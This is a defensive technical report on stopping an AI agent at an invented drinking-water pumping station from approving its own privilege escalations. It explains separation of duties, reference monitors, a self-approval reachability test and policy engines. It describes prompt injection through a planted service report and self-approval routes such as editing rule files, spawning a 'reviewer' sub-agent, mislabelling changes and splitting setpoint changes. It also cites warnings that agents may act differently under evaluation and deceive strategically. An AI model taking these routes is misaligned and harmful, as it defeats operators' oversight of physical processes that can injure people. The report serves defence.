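# Keeping an AI agent from approving its own escalation in industrial control environments

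## The control network of a plant and the three powers an agent may ask for

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and drives physical processes, such as the pumps of a waterworks or the turbines of a power station. Operators have begun to connect it to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses and calls tools to reach a goal with limited human involvement. A cautious operator gives an agent little access at first, perhaps only permission to read sensor data. Eventually a task needs more access, and the agent can ask for it. Making sure the agent can never grant its own request is an access control problem, and it starts with the layout of the plant's network.

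This report uses an invented pumping station as its worked example throughout. Two pumps lift drinking water to a reservoir on a hill. Each pump has its own programmable logic controller (PLC-1 and PLC-2), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves and motors. A separate safety controller can stop both pumps. An edge gateway, GW-1, collects data and runs applications. Every remote session into the control network must pass through a guarded computer called a jump host. A maintenance agent has read-only access to the station's data.

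### From the pump to the office

Each PLC runs a control loop, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in its 2023 guide to OT security. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to the controller. The controller uses that value and a setpoint (the target) to calculate a command, which it sends to an actuator such as a valve or a motor. At the station, PLC-1 compares the measured flow with its flow setpoint and speeds up or slows down the pump. Loops repeat every few milliseconds in some processes and every few minutes in others.

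Operators watch the loop and change setpoints on a screen called the human-machine interface. Engineers change the program inside the PLC from a separate computer, the engineering workstation. Permission to load a new program is broader than permission to change a single setpoint, because the program determines how the controller responds to every setpoint it receives.

Engineers commonly sort this equipment into the levels of the Purdue model. The version below follows *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies. The buffer zone comes from NIST's version.

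| Level | What sits there | At the invented station |
|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors and actuators | Flow and pressure sensors, pump motors |
| 1, local controllers | PLCs and similar devices | PLC-1 and PLC-2 |
| 2, local supervision | Operator screens and supervisory software | The operators' screen |
| 3, site-wide supervision | Production management systems, historians (databases of past readings) | The station's historian |
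| Buffer zone (DMZ) | Systems that pass data and sessions between plant and office | The jump host |
| 4 and 5, enterprise | Office and business systems | The water company's office network |

The buffer zone, or demilitarized zone (DMZ), is a small network between the office and the plant, with firewalls that stop traffic from passing directly between the two. NIST recommends firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so that an office computer at level 4 cannot connect directly to a PLC at level 1. Some plants go further and install a unidirectional gateway, which lets data through in only one direction.

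An edge gateway is harder to place in this stack. It collects data from sensors and controllers close to the process, works on the data there, and bridges to other networks, which may include the vendor's cloud. GW-1 is therefore partly inside the control network and partly outside it.

The safety controller brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. At the station, it stops the pumps if the pressure in the outlet pipe climbs too high. Engineers often build the safety system to be independent of the ordinary controllers so that a fault in them cannot disable it. That independence is weaker in some modern plants, where, as NIST notes, vendors combine control and safety functions or let the two systems exchange data.

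A wrong command in such a network moves physical equipment. NIST counts unauthorised changes to commands or alarm thresholds among the incidents that can damage equipment or endanger human life, and interference with a safety system can do the same. A setpoint can do harm by exceeding what the equipment can bear or, even at a moderate value, by changing faster than the process can absorb. If a pump on a water main stops abruptly, the resulting pressure wave can burst the pipe and endanger anyone working nearby.

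By August 2026, intruders had reached internet-facing PLCs at water systems in at least seven US states, and operators lost monitoring or control, according to the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency, as cited in Help Net Security's *Your security program knows about the firewall* (2026). Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set in its lab* (2026) reports that pressure loss and flooding followed at some utilities. Nobody has publicly attributed these incidents to AI. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, polled nearly 700 IT and security professionals across industry. The share who reported an incident that affected safety, a wider category than injury, rose from 8% to 13% in a year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026).

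Controllers have few defenses of their own. OT equipment often stays in service for 10 to 15 years, and many older systems lack encryption, error logging or even password protection. Such a PLC carries out any well-formed command it receives, whoever sent it, so something upstream has to check the sender's authority. IEC 62443 is the international series of standards for securing industrial automation and control systems. One part, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2024), sets out the security policies and procedures a plant's owner needs.

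### Agents, tool calls and prompt injection

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. Its developers usually build in some randomness, so the same input does not always produce the same answer. On its own, the model cannot open a valve or read a sensor. To turn the model into an agent, a developer wraps it in ordinary software and gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the input values it requires.

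A tool call is a request that the model writes in the agreed format, such as the name of a tool that reads sensor history with "pump 1 inlet pressure, last 24 hours" as its input. The surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text. The model may then make another call or give a final answer. Tool calls can control machinery as well as query databases. In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026), each module of a factory has its own tool server, which turns an agent's call into a command over OPC UA, a common industrial communication standard. Because the model only writes the request and other software executes it, that software can check whether the call is allowed before running it.

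An agent receives everything it reads through the same channel as its instructions. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text that reads like an instruction where the agent will find it, and the model may act on that text as though its operator had written it. At the pumping station, a service report might contain a sentence telling the reader to open a connection for a certain outside account before any further diagnosis. CISA and its partners list prompt injection among the security risks particular to AI. They also warn of hallucination, in which a model produces a plausible but false statement with no attacker involved. In either case, the agent's request can look reasonable, and the person who receives it cannot reliably tell from its wording where it came from.

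### What agents do in plants in 2026

Most industrial deployments of AI agents are in an early phase of monitoring and notification, according to Krans and Idzikowski (2026) in *Agentic AI in OT*, an article on the IEEE Computer Society's website. In their typical case, an agent notices that a machine's failures track the number of operating cycles rather than the calendar and recommends a new maintenance schedule. An operator then reviews the evidence and decides. In the next phase, they expect engineers to test an agent's recommendations on a digital twin, a software replica of the plant, before applying them. They regard full autonomy, with an agent rewriting control logic in real time, as a longer-term prospect. Even then, they expect people to keep oversight of hazardous processes, because models that work well in normal conditions can fail at physical extremes.

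Krans and Idzikowski work for an engineering integrator and offer their judgement as practitioners, without counts to support it. They also report that engineers and operators are already trying out AI tools on the plant floor, often without clear rules on how those tools may interact with critical systems.

A second, more active line of research uses agents to draft control code. Two earlier research systems, *LLM4PLC* and *Agents4PLC*, generate PLC programs with language models and combine generation with verification. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) presents a programming agent that draws on information about the plant. The code such an agent drafts does not affect the process until an engineer loads it.

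Researchers have also let language models control equipment directly. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of the field, describes greenhouse studies in which versions of an OpenAI model regulated the climate around live plants. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), agents receive events from a production system and respond with commands in a fixed format, which separate software services carry out. These experiments show that the technique can work, but not how it would perform over years in a plant where a mistake could injure someone.

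Survey figures suggest that some plants already let AI do more than read data, but the figures cover AI of every kind, not only LLM agents. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports that 37% of organisations in a 2026 SANS Institute survey had deployed or were piloting AI for OT automation, production optimisation or process control. Among the operating deployments, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, most of them through a cloud connection. The security vendor OPSWAT sponsored and co-presented the webcast on the results, SANS Institute's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), so the exact numbers should be treated with some caution.

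For another 26% of operational deployments, respondents were unsure whether their system could write at all. Such a system typically combines an AI platform, a cloud host and an automation vendor's equipment, and none of the three suppliers documents what the combination can do. An owner who is unsure of this would have trouble noticing that an agent had gained a new power, let alone deciding whether it should have it.

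### The position of the nine agencies

The December 2025 guidance, signed by agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, is the closest thing to an official international view. It places LLMs, for now, mainly in the business layers (levels 4 and 5), where they might work on data exported from the plant. It places other machine-learning models in the layers below.

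CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to restrict, but not ban, AI's active control of OT where no human is in the loop, both for safety and because an AI system may respond too slowly for the process. They urge caution where AI does influence control directly, since a problem can grow before operators notice it. If an AI system updates control logic, they say the operator should build in points where a person intervenes. They are blunter about LLMs, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for OT.

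They also want data to flow outwards, with the plant pushing readings to the AI system. The system then needs no standing connection into the OT network and cannot become a permanent route for an attacker. At the pumping station, the maintenance agent would work from a copy of the sensor readings. A command to PLC-1 has to travel into the network, so even limited write access gives up part of that protection.

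Humans remain responsible for functional safety, meaning the physical safety of people and property. NSA's (2025) summary of the guidance also calls for a human in the loop for critical decisions and for fail-safe mechanisms that limit the damage when something goes wrong. The guidance is voluntary and leaves much of the design work to the plant's owner, because "a human in the loop" does not specify what the human sees, what the approval covers, or what stops a command from bypassing that person.

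### Three requests from one agent

Pump 1 at the invented station has a recurring fault. When the pressure at its inlet falls too low, bubbles of vapour form in the water and collapse against the impeller, the rotating part that moves the water. This is cavitation, and it wears the metal away. The agent finds the pattern in the pressure and vibration records and makes three requests:

- (a) two hours of write access to one setpoint on PLC-1, the flow setpoint, to test whether a lower flow stops the cavitation;
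- (b) a remote connection for the pump's vendor to GW-1, so that the vendor's engineer can examine the vibration data;
- (c) a new version of the analytics application on GW-1, to detect the fault earlier.

Each request is for an escalation, meaning any change that gives the agent power it did not have: a new privilege, a new network path, or the ability to run code where it could not before. A competent human technician might well ask for the same three things.

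The write access is a privilege grant, a new permission for an existing account. It looks like the most dangerous of the requests because it affects the process immediately. It is also the easiest to specify precisely, since it covers one controller, one value and one period of time. These limits hold only if some component enforces them, and an older PLC may be unable to restrict an account to writing a single setpoint.

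The vendor connection opens a new remote-access path. It puts another party on a machine inside the station, from which that party can reach whatever GW-1 can reach, and it stays open until someone closes it. The request is easy to underrate because the agent's own permissions don't change. The agencies advise routing new connections of this kind through the plant's existing DMZ or jump host.

Updating the analytics application would let the agent put code on the edge gateway. Software on GW-1 can use the connections and credentials the gateway provides, which may go well beyond the agent's own. Help Net Security reports that in Booz Allen's laboratory test, a single gateway held live sessions to fourteen devices, including every programmable controller that the AI model under test had identified. That gateway served the operators' screens, and an edge gateway with a tighter configuration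 would hold fewer sessions. Still, whether the agent wrote the new version or only chose it, that code would keep running inside the station after the agent's session ended, while the access list would still correctly show the agent as read-only.

Any of these requests may deserve approval. The danger is self-approval, in which an escalation takes effect through decisions, keys or rules that the agent itself can control. An agent can bypass formal approval if it can edit the list of permitted connections or holds the key GW-1 uses to check new software. Separation of duties, the rule that no single party may both request and approve the same sensitive action, prohibits such arrangements in principle.

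## Why the agent that asks must not be able to approve

Businesses applied separation of duties to clerks and payments long before computer scientists restated it for machines in a handful of papers from 1972 to 1988. These papers explain why the rule helps and what properties the mechanism enforcing it must have. One also describes how a program with proper permissions can end up doing something its user had no right to do.

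### From two keys to separate duties

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial on guarding stored data, recommends separation of privilege, which means that a lock should need two keys where practical. The blog post *Star Wars and Separation of Privilege* reproduces the paper's reasoning. Once the mechanism is locked, the owner can give the keys to different people, organisations or programs, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise what the lock protects.

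Of the items on that list, deception matters most for an agent. An attacker can mislead the agent by planting a sentence in a service report it reads. If the supervisor holds a second key, the attacker has to mislead the supervisor as well. The second key adds little protection if both keys are kept in the same place.

In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought the accountants' version of the rule into computer security. They argued that a company has more to fear from false or unauthorised changes to its records than from leaked secrets, which were the main concern of military security at the time. They proposed dividing each transaction among several people, so that one employee orders the goods, another records the delivery and a third pays the invoice. A fraud then needs at least two of them to conspire. Similarly, whoever certifies a program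 for changing the records may not also run it. A pump's setpoint resembles such a record because an unauthorised change to it matters far more than its disclosure.

The paper prompted a workshop that October, recorded in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. Nash and Poland examined a commercial product widely used to protect financial transactions and found that it failed Clark and Wilson's rules, even though it enforced a sensible policy that included separation of duty. They also gave a real commercial example of a "dynamic" policy, under which one person may hold both roles but may not play both in the same transaction. A small waterworks needs that flexibility for its staff, since the engineer who requests a change on Monday may have to approve a colleague's on Tuesday. It doesn't need that flexibility for an agent, which can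 be barred from approving anything.

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, includes separation of duties as control AC-5. An organisation that follows it identifies which duties to separate and sets its access permissions accordingly. NIST adds that the staff who administer access should not also administer the audit records. Otherwise the person who grants an improper permission can remove the evidence.

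### The component that enforces the rule

A rule about who may approve is only as reliable as the component that applies it. Anderson (1972) worked out the requirements for such a component in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson was worried about the "malicious user", someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to get around the controls. An AI agent is in much the same position, whatever its intentions, because it has a legitimate account and can write code.

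Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a component that checks every access a program attempts against the accesses authorised for the user on whose behalf it runs. He set three conditions for it:

- Nobody can tamper with it. If a user can alter the checker, its answers guarantee nothing.
- It runs every time, for every program, including the operating system itself.
- It is small enough for engineers to analyse and test, exhaustively if necessary. Operating systems of the day ran to more than 100,000 instructions with unrestricted privileges, and Anderson thought it virtually impossible to validate them.

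Each condition can fail at the pumping station. The first fails if the agent can edit the rule file. If the vendor can also reach GW-1 without going through the jump host, checks at the jump host don't cover every session. A language model that judges requests is far too large and variable to test in Anderson's sense, which is one reason to put the decision in a separate policy engine.

Even a sound checker can apply the wrong person's authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Customers ran a compiler, a program that translates source code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. When a customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging output, the operating system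 allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing data was lost.

The customer could not have overwritten that file directly. Hardy argued that the compiler carried authority from two sources, the customer and its own permission, and could not keep them apart. He proposed capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry the permission to use it. With capabilities, the compiler would have used only the customer's permission to write the debugging output, and the attempt would have failed.

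Plants have many such deputies. For example, a program that installs software on GW-1 needs broad permissions there. If it accepts a file and a destination from the agent and acts with its own permissions, the agent can write wherever the installer can.

### A test for self-approval

An organisation chart will not reveal whether an agent can approve its own request, because control also runs through passwords, files and programs. An owner with a complete list of who controls what can find out with a short procedure:

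1. Start a set with every credential the agent holds, including accounts, keys and open sessions.
2. Add every account, key, rule file, pipeline or sub-agent that something already in the set can use, write, issue or reset. A pipeline is a program that automatically builds software or copies files into service. A sub-agent is a second agent that the first one starts for part of a task.
3. Repeat the second step until a round adds nothing.

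Let C be the finished set. Each sensitive action has one or more sufficient combinations of approvals, A₁, A₂ and so on. Self-approval is possible if C contains every approval in at least one combination (Aⱼ ⊆ C for some j). A stricter rule forbids C from containing any approval in any combination.

The two rules differ when an action needs more than one approval. Suppose a change to PLC-1 needs approval from both the shift supervisor and the duty engineer, and the agent works inside the engineer's login session. The weaker rule allows the change because the agent controls only one of the two approvals. The stricter rule blocks it. This matters because only the supervisor is left to check the agent's request, and the supervisor may check it less carefully, believing that an engineer already has.

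An action that requires no approval has an empty combination, which is a subset of every set, so unguarded write access to a controller fails the test immediately. If the rule file is in C, the agent can write new combinations into that file, and the list has to include those. A vault that needs two administrators' keys to open is added to C only once both keys are in C.

The procedure always finishes, because every round except the last adds at least one item. A list of n items therefore takes at most n + 1 rounds. An engineer could do it on paper for a small station.

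### The test at the pumping station

Suppose the water company keeps its configuration files in a repository, a shared store that records every version of each file. The maintenance agent has an account there for its analysis scripts. To save effort, an administrator gave that account write permission for the whole repository.

The approval rules are in the same repository, in a file that lists who must approve which action. Each night a pipeline copies this file to the approval service, the program that grants access once it has the required approvals. The pipeline also installs applications on GW-1, following a job file that is also in the repository. The shift supervisor approves requests with a personal hardware key. The supervisor opens vendor connections by hand, after logging in to the jump host separately.

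| Round | What joins the set | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The agent's read-only data account and its repository account | The agent holds both |
| 1 | The approval-rule file and the pipeline's job file | The repository account can write both |
| 2 | The pipeline | It carries out whatever its job file lists |
| 3 | The installation account on GW-1 | The pipeline uses it |
| 4 | Nothing | The procedure stops |

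The supervisor's hardware key is never added to the set, but request (a), for write access to the flow setpoint on PLC-1, is still unsafe. The agent can change the rule file so that its own account counts as the approver, and the approval service will apply the new version after the next nightly copy. The rules will then no longer require the supervisor's approval, so nobody has to steal or forge it.

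Request (c), for the new analytics application, fails more directly because the agent can edit the job file that lists what the pipeline installs. Request (b) passes because nothing in the set can use or reset the supervisor's login on the jump host.

To fix this, the company could move the rule file and the job file to a second repository, where the agent can propose changes but only named engineers can accept them. The agent can still ask. When the company runs the test again, the set contains only the agent's two accounts and its own scripts.

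A password reset can still undo the repair. Suppose the second repository's administrator recovers forgotten passwords through the maintenance mailbox, which the agent reads to find service reports. The administrator's account then joins the set, and both files return to the set with it. A list of the agent's permissions wouldn't reveal this, because the agent has none on the second repository.

The result also depends on how complete the list is. Some respondents to the SANS survey did not know whether a system could write to the controllers, and an owner in that position may leave a route off the list. The list also leaves out software flaws that nobody has found yet.

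### The safety question of 1976

The test is a simple case of a problem that computer scientists have studied for fifty years. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) represented permissions as an access matrix, a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might act on, and the permitted actions in the cells. A fixed list of commands can change the table. Each checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, rows or columns. The "safety" question is whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that lacked it.

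Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine, for every permission system, whether a right can leak. They showed that permissions can simulate a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. Rows in the permission table stand for the cells of the machine's tape, rights encode the symbols on it, and commands carry out the machine's steps. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can predict for every machine whether that will happen.

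The paper that proved this result stressed that safety can still be settled for an individual system. If commands cannot create anything new, safety is decidable, though the time needed probably grows exponentially in the worst case. According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system that same year in which the time needed grows only in proportion to the system's size. *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, by Li and Tripunitara, disputes the "myth" that safety is undecidable in discretionary access control, the common arrangement in which owners pass on rights to their own files. For one classic scheme of this kind, it gives an algorithm whose running time grows with the cube of the input size.

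The station's test stays easy because it works on a finite list and never removes anything from the set, even if an expiry date or a condition would stop the agent in practice. It can therefore raise false alarms, but these are better than missed problems. The list can stay finite even when an agent can create accounts or sub-agents, because one entry can stand for everything a credential is able to create, provided that entry carries the most power any of them could receive.

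"Write" in the test has to include "delete". Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* traces an error in one of the 1976 proofs to a faulty assumption that the systems it covered are monotonic, which means roughly that removing something never opens a new possibility. That assumption might also fail at the station. If the approval service treats a missing rule file as permission, an agent that can only delete the file is as dangerous as one that can edit it.

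Harrison and colleagues also addressed an objection that a plant manager might raise, that every system is trivially unsafe because the supervisor can always grant access. They advised removing reliable parties from the table before testing. The station's test has the same effect because it starts from the agent's credentials alone. It excludes the supervisor only as long as the agent cannot act in the supervisor's name.

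### Routes to self-approval

A company is more likely to give an agent an approver's account by accident, while trying to save time, than on purpose. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* covers several of the ways this happens. Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published this joint guidance in May 2026. They wrote it for IT in general and refer OT readers to CISA's earlier guidance for advice on governance.

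One way an agent could approve its own request is through an engineer's open session. If an engineer starts the agent on a workstation already logged in to the approval system, and the agent can operate that browser, the system will accept its clicks as the engineer's and log them under the engineer's name. The agencies want each agent to have its own identity and keys, and they want systems to refuse any agent or key missing from a trusted register. These measures help only if the agent also runs somewhere without access to a person's open sessions.

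A shared service account causes the same confusion between programs. Companies often create one account for several automated tasks. If the task that submits requests and the task that marks them as approved both log in with it, any program that can submit a request can also approve it. The agencies warn about secret keys that several agents share or that never change, because an attacker who steals one can act under a trusted identity.

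Many other files and settings give the same power as the rule file at the pumping station, including a list of approvers, a firewall configuration or the membership of an administrators' group. For example, someone who can add a name to the approvers' group doesn't need an approver's password.

An agent may also be able to create its own approver. The agencies note that some agentic systems start sub-agents without human involvement. If the maintenance agent can start a sub-agent, call it "reviewer" and write its instructions, the log will show two parties even though there is only one. In the test, the reviewer enters the set in the first round because the agent issued it. An independently run agent with its own credentials is a harder case, and belongs with approval by two people.

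An agent that decides whether its own changes need approval may be able to avoid the approver. Suppose the company requires approval for "significant" updates to GW-1 and leaves the agent to label each one. If the agent labels its new analytics application a minor fix, no human sees the request, yet the agent has forged nothing and broken no rule. The agent may also mislabel the change by honest mistake.

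Approvals that remain valid after they are needed can have a similar effect, which is a reason to limit each one to a single action and a short time.

### Privileges and approval thresholds in the May 2026 guidance

On the last of these routes, the agencies say that system designers or operators should decide when human approval is required and should not delegate that decision to the AI system. CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents* highlights the same point. The agencies also recommend sorting an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring human approval before any high-impact action.

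The threshold for requiring approval has to depend on facts that the agent cannot reword. A tool call names the tool and the device, so an operator can require approval for every write to PLC-1 and every installation on GW-1, however the agent describes them. Size limits are weaker because an agent could split a large change into small ones. If changes of up to 5% in the flow setpoint need no approval, it could make several in a row and reach a value that nobody would have approved in one step. The limit should therefore apply to the total change over a period.

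The wording on privileges is less clear. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell developers to "prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges". The same sentence also covers unapproved delegation and ends with the qualifier "without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". If the qualifier applies only to delegation, the ban on agents changing their own privileges is absolute. If it applies to both, an agent could raise its own privileges as long as the change expired and left a record. A plant should adopt the first reading because the second would permit self-approval.

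Even the strict reading does not cover indirect changes. At the pumping station, the agent edits only the rule file, which is a text file, and the approval service later modifies the agent's privileges on its behalf. An owner who checks only for direct changes would find nothing wrong. The recommendation is also easy for a plant owner to miss, because the agencies placed it in a list about third-party components in a chapter meant mainly for developers and vendors.

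They also recommend running agents in environments where the agents cannot write to the logs, and holding any request to delete a log until a human has reviewed it. This applies to software the separation between access and audit that NIST describes under AC-5.

The guidance also advises organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is a much broader limit. Write access to a controller that drives a drinking-water pump hardly fits that description, even if limited to two hours and one setpoint. An owner who follows the advice closely would refuse request (a) no matter who was available to approve it.

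### Whether good training makes the rule unnecessary

A developer might object that these precautions treat the agent as an adversary. Developers train models to stay within their authority. A model that did so reliably would not approve its own requests even if it could, so the plant would gain little from separate accounts and slower approvals. The delay does matter, because the pump keeps cavitating and its impeller keeps wearing while request (a) waits for a supervisor.

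The objection depends on knowing that the model is reliable, which has to be learned largely from testing. The six agencies warn that LLM-based agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation and may bypass system-level instructions to reach their objectives. They add that some AI systems have shown that they can deceive strategically, such as by giving false information or hiding what they can do. The agencies give no rates, so an owner cannot use these warnings to estimate how often a particular agent would exceed its authority. But the warnings do make good test results weaker evidence that an agent will behave well in a plant.

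An agent can also do harm by following instructions. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply the patch everywhere and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. The same can happen when an agent mistakes a planted instruction for one from its operator. Better training may make such mistakes rarer, but CyberScoop notes that some companies have admitted prompt injection may never be solved.

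Training the model does not stop an attacker who steals the agent's key and uses it directly, because the model is not involved. If the key gives write access to the rule file, the attacker can rewrite the rules, just as the agent could.

Separation of duties makes sense even when employees are honest. A company that trusts its bookkeeper still has someone else sign the large cheques, partly because a mistake or a stolen signature can cost as much as fraud. The same reasoning applies to an agent, and a supplier may also replace the agent's model with a new version whose behaviour nobody at the plant has observed. The set C stays the same after such an update as long as the agent's credentials and permissions do, so the owner can know what the new model can approve without first learning how it behaves.

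Good training still helps. A better-trained model makes fewer mistaken requests, which leaves the supervisor more time for each one. Training also matters after approval, because once the agent has its two hours of write access to the flow setpoint, separation of duties does not stop it from choosing a bad value within the permitted range.

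## A separate policy engine that decides on privilege grants

At the pumping station, one approval service has so far applied the rules in the file, which the agent can no longer edit. A safer design divides this work among three programs. A policy engine, which runs outside the model, applies fixed rules to each request and returns an answer. If the answer is favourable, a credential service issues a temporary key. An enforcement point checks that key and carries out or blocks each command. Engineers can keep each program small enough to test, as Anderson required.

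The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a central decision point of this kind, which checks identity and permission at every request.

### From request to expiry

In request (a), the agent wants to lower the flow setpoint on PLC-1, which now stands at 50 litres per second. It fills in a form:

```
requester:  maintenance-agent
action:     write-setpoint
target:     PLC-1 flow setpoint
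range:      35 to 45 litres per second
duration:   2 hours
reason:     "Test whether a lower flow stops the cavitation in pump 1"
```

The policy engine identifies the requester by the cryptographic key that authenticates the connection. It does not rely on the name in the first line of the request, because the agent could type any name there.

The form doesn't show whether 35 litres per second is safe for the pump, so the engine looks up the pump's limits in the company's equipment register. It also checks the operators' system to confirm that pump 2 is available, and the staff roster to see who is on duty. The agent must have no write access to any of these sources. If the agent kept the equipment register up to date as part of its maintenance work, it could raise a pump's limit and then request a value within the new limit. The test for self-approval should therefore cover every source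 of facts the engine uses, as well as the rule file.

The engine then returns one of three decisions: deny, permit, or permit after approval by named people. Request (a) needs approval from both the shift supervisor and the duty engineer. Once both approve, the credential service issues a credential.

*AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a credential that would nearly suit this purpose. It is a short record that names the agent, action, target and session, and sets an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. A cryptographic signature lets the enforcement point detect any later change to the record. In the paper's banking example, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. For request (a), the credential might last two hours and cover six writes. It would also need a field for the permitted range of values, which AgentCap's credential lacks.

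An old PLC cannot read such a credential, so the company puts the enforcement point on a separate small computer in front of PLC-1. A firewall closes every other route from the agent to the controller. At each write, the enforcement point checks the signature, the expiry time, the number of writes remaining, the caller's identity and the value. It also checks whether anyone has revoked the credential. If the reservoir runs low after an hour, the supervisor can revoke the credential, and the next write will fail.

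A single check when the agent starts would not be enough. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a customer-support agent that keeps relying on its first authorisation after an attacker takes over one of its components. The attacker then reaches account-management functions that should have required a new check.

After two hours the credential expires and the agent can no longer write, but PLC-1 keeps the last value it received. If that was 35 litres per second, the pump keeps running at 35 until someone changes the value. The approval therefore needs to name the value to restore and who will restore it.

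### One rule set and three answers

The rules for the maintenance agent might look like this:

```
If no rule below applies: DENY

Rule 1, routine reading
  PERMIT
    if action is "read"
    and target is in the data copy outside the control network
    and duration is at most 1 day

Rule 2, setpoint trial
  PERMIT AFTER APPROVAL by shift supervisor and duty engineer
    if requester is maintenance-agent
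    and action is "write-setpoint"
    and target is the PLC-1 flow setpoint
    and the whole range lies within the limits in the equipment register
    and duration is at most 2 hours
    and the operators' system shows pump 2 as available

Rule 3, never for agents
  DENY, whatever the other rules return
    if requester is an agent
    and target is the safety controller or the rule file
```

Suppose the register gives pump 1 a range of 30 to 60 litres per second, because too little flow would let the water inside the pump overheat.

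| Request | Facts the engine looks up | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Read pump 2's vibration history for one day | The history is in the data copy | Permit, under rule 1 |
| Write 35 to 45 litres per second to PLC-1 for two hours | Limits are 30 and 60; pump 2 is available | Permit after approval, under rule 2 |
| Write 20 to 45 litres per second to PLC-1 for two hours | Limits are 30 and 60; pump 2 is available | Deny, because no rule applies |

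The last request fails even though no rule mentions 20 litres. This is default deny, and a plant needs it because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might ask for. If the company installs a chlorine-dosing controller and forgets to add a rule for it, the agent cannot write to that controller.

Errors can weaken this protection. Cedar, a language for writing access rules that Amazon uses in its cloud services, ignores any rule that produces an error, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024). The engine becomes stricter when it ignores a permission and more lenient when it ignores a prohibition. Rule 2 makes pump 2's availability a condition of the permission, so a missing status leads to a denial. If the company had instead written a rule forbidding setpoint trials while the pump is out of service, and the operators' system failed to supply the pump's status, the engine would ignore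 that prohibition and another rule might allow the request.

The agent also needs to learn why its request failed. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) returns the reason for a denial to the agent so that it can try something permitted, such as a trial that starts at 30 litres per second. The same message would help an attacker find the limits. AgentCap discourages such probing by giving each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% with every denial or abnormal result. After two of these in a row, the score is 0.39 and the agent loses its write access. After a third, the score is 0.27 and the system revokes all the agent's permissions.

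### Repeatable answers and untrusted reasons

The engine has to return the same answer whenever it gets the same request, facts and rules. Engineers can then test the rules before using them and, after an accident, replay a logged request to find out why the engine permitted it. The log has to include the facts, such as a pump's status, and the version of the rules, since either may have changed by the time of the replay.

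If a fixed rule denies a request once, an agent also gains nothing by repeating it, because the rule will keep denying it as long as the facts stay the same. If a checker instead wrongly permitted a forbidden request 1% of the time, at random, an agent that sent it 100 times would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one approval.

The engine decides without considering the agent's stated reason. The supervisor may find the reason useful, but the engine must not treat a sentence such as "the duty engineer has already agreed" as evidence that the engineer agreed, because the model may have made it up or copied it from a planted instruction. AgentCap gives the agent's explanation a limited role by requiring each request to name a purpose from a fixed list and making the credential valid only for that purpose. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao do not accept the stated purpose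 as proof of good intent, because the model supplies it.

Some systems let a model supply facts. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which a model reads the surrounding text and fills in certain fields from a fixed set of values, such as whether an address came from an untrusted source. Fixed rules then produce the answer. This limits what a deceived model can affect, but if the model marks an attacker's address as trusted, the engine will apply sound rules to a false fact. A plant can mostly avoid the problem because its pump limits and duty rosters are already structured data.

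### What policy languages can express and prove

The company can write these rules in an existing language, such as Rego, which is used by the popular open-source policy engine Open Policy Agent and based on the database query language Datalog. A Rego rule can return structured data, so for request (a) it could return a list of the people who must approve. Cedar returns only allow or deny, so the company's software would have to pass in the approvals collected so far as facts and query Cedar again whenever a new one arrived.

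*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes an authorisation language that is deliberately less expressive so that its rule sets are easier to analyse. It has no general loops or side effects, so every evaluation finishes and the order of the rules makes no difference. Cutler and colleagues also built a translator that turns Cedar rules into input for an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions and can prove when none exist. They report that no earlier authorisation language had a translation that was exact and always solvable.

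With such a tool, an engineer can check every possible request at once, for example to see whether any request from an agent to the safety controller could ever be permitted. The solver either finds such a request or proves that none exists, whereas a thousand successful test requests could still miss one that would be permitted.

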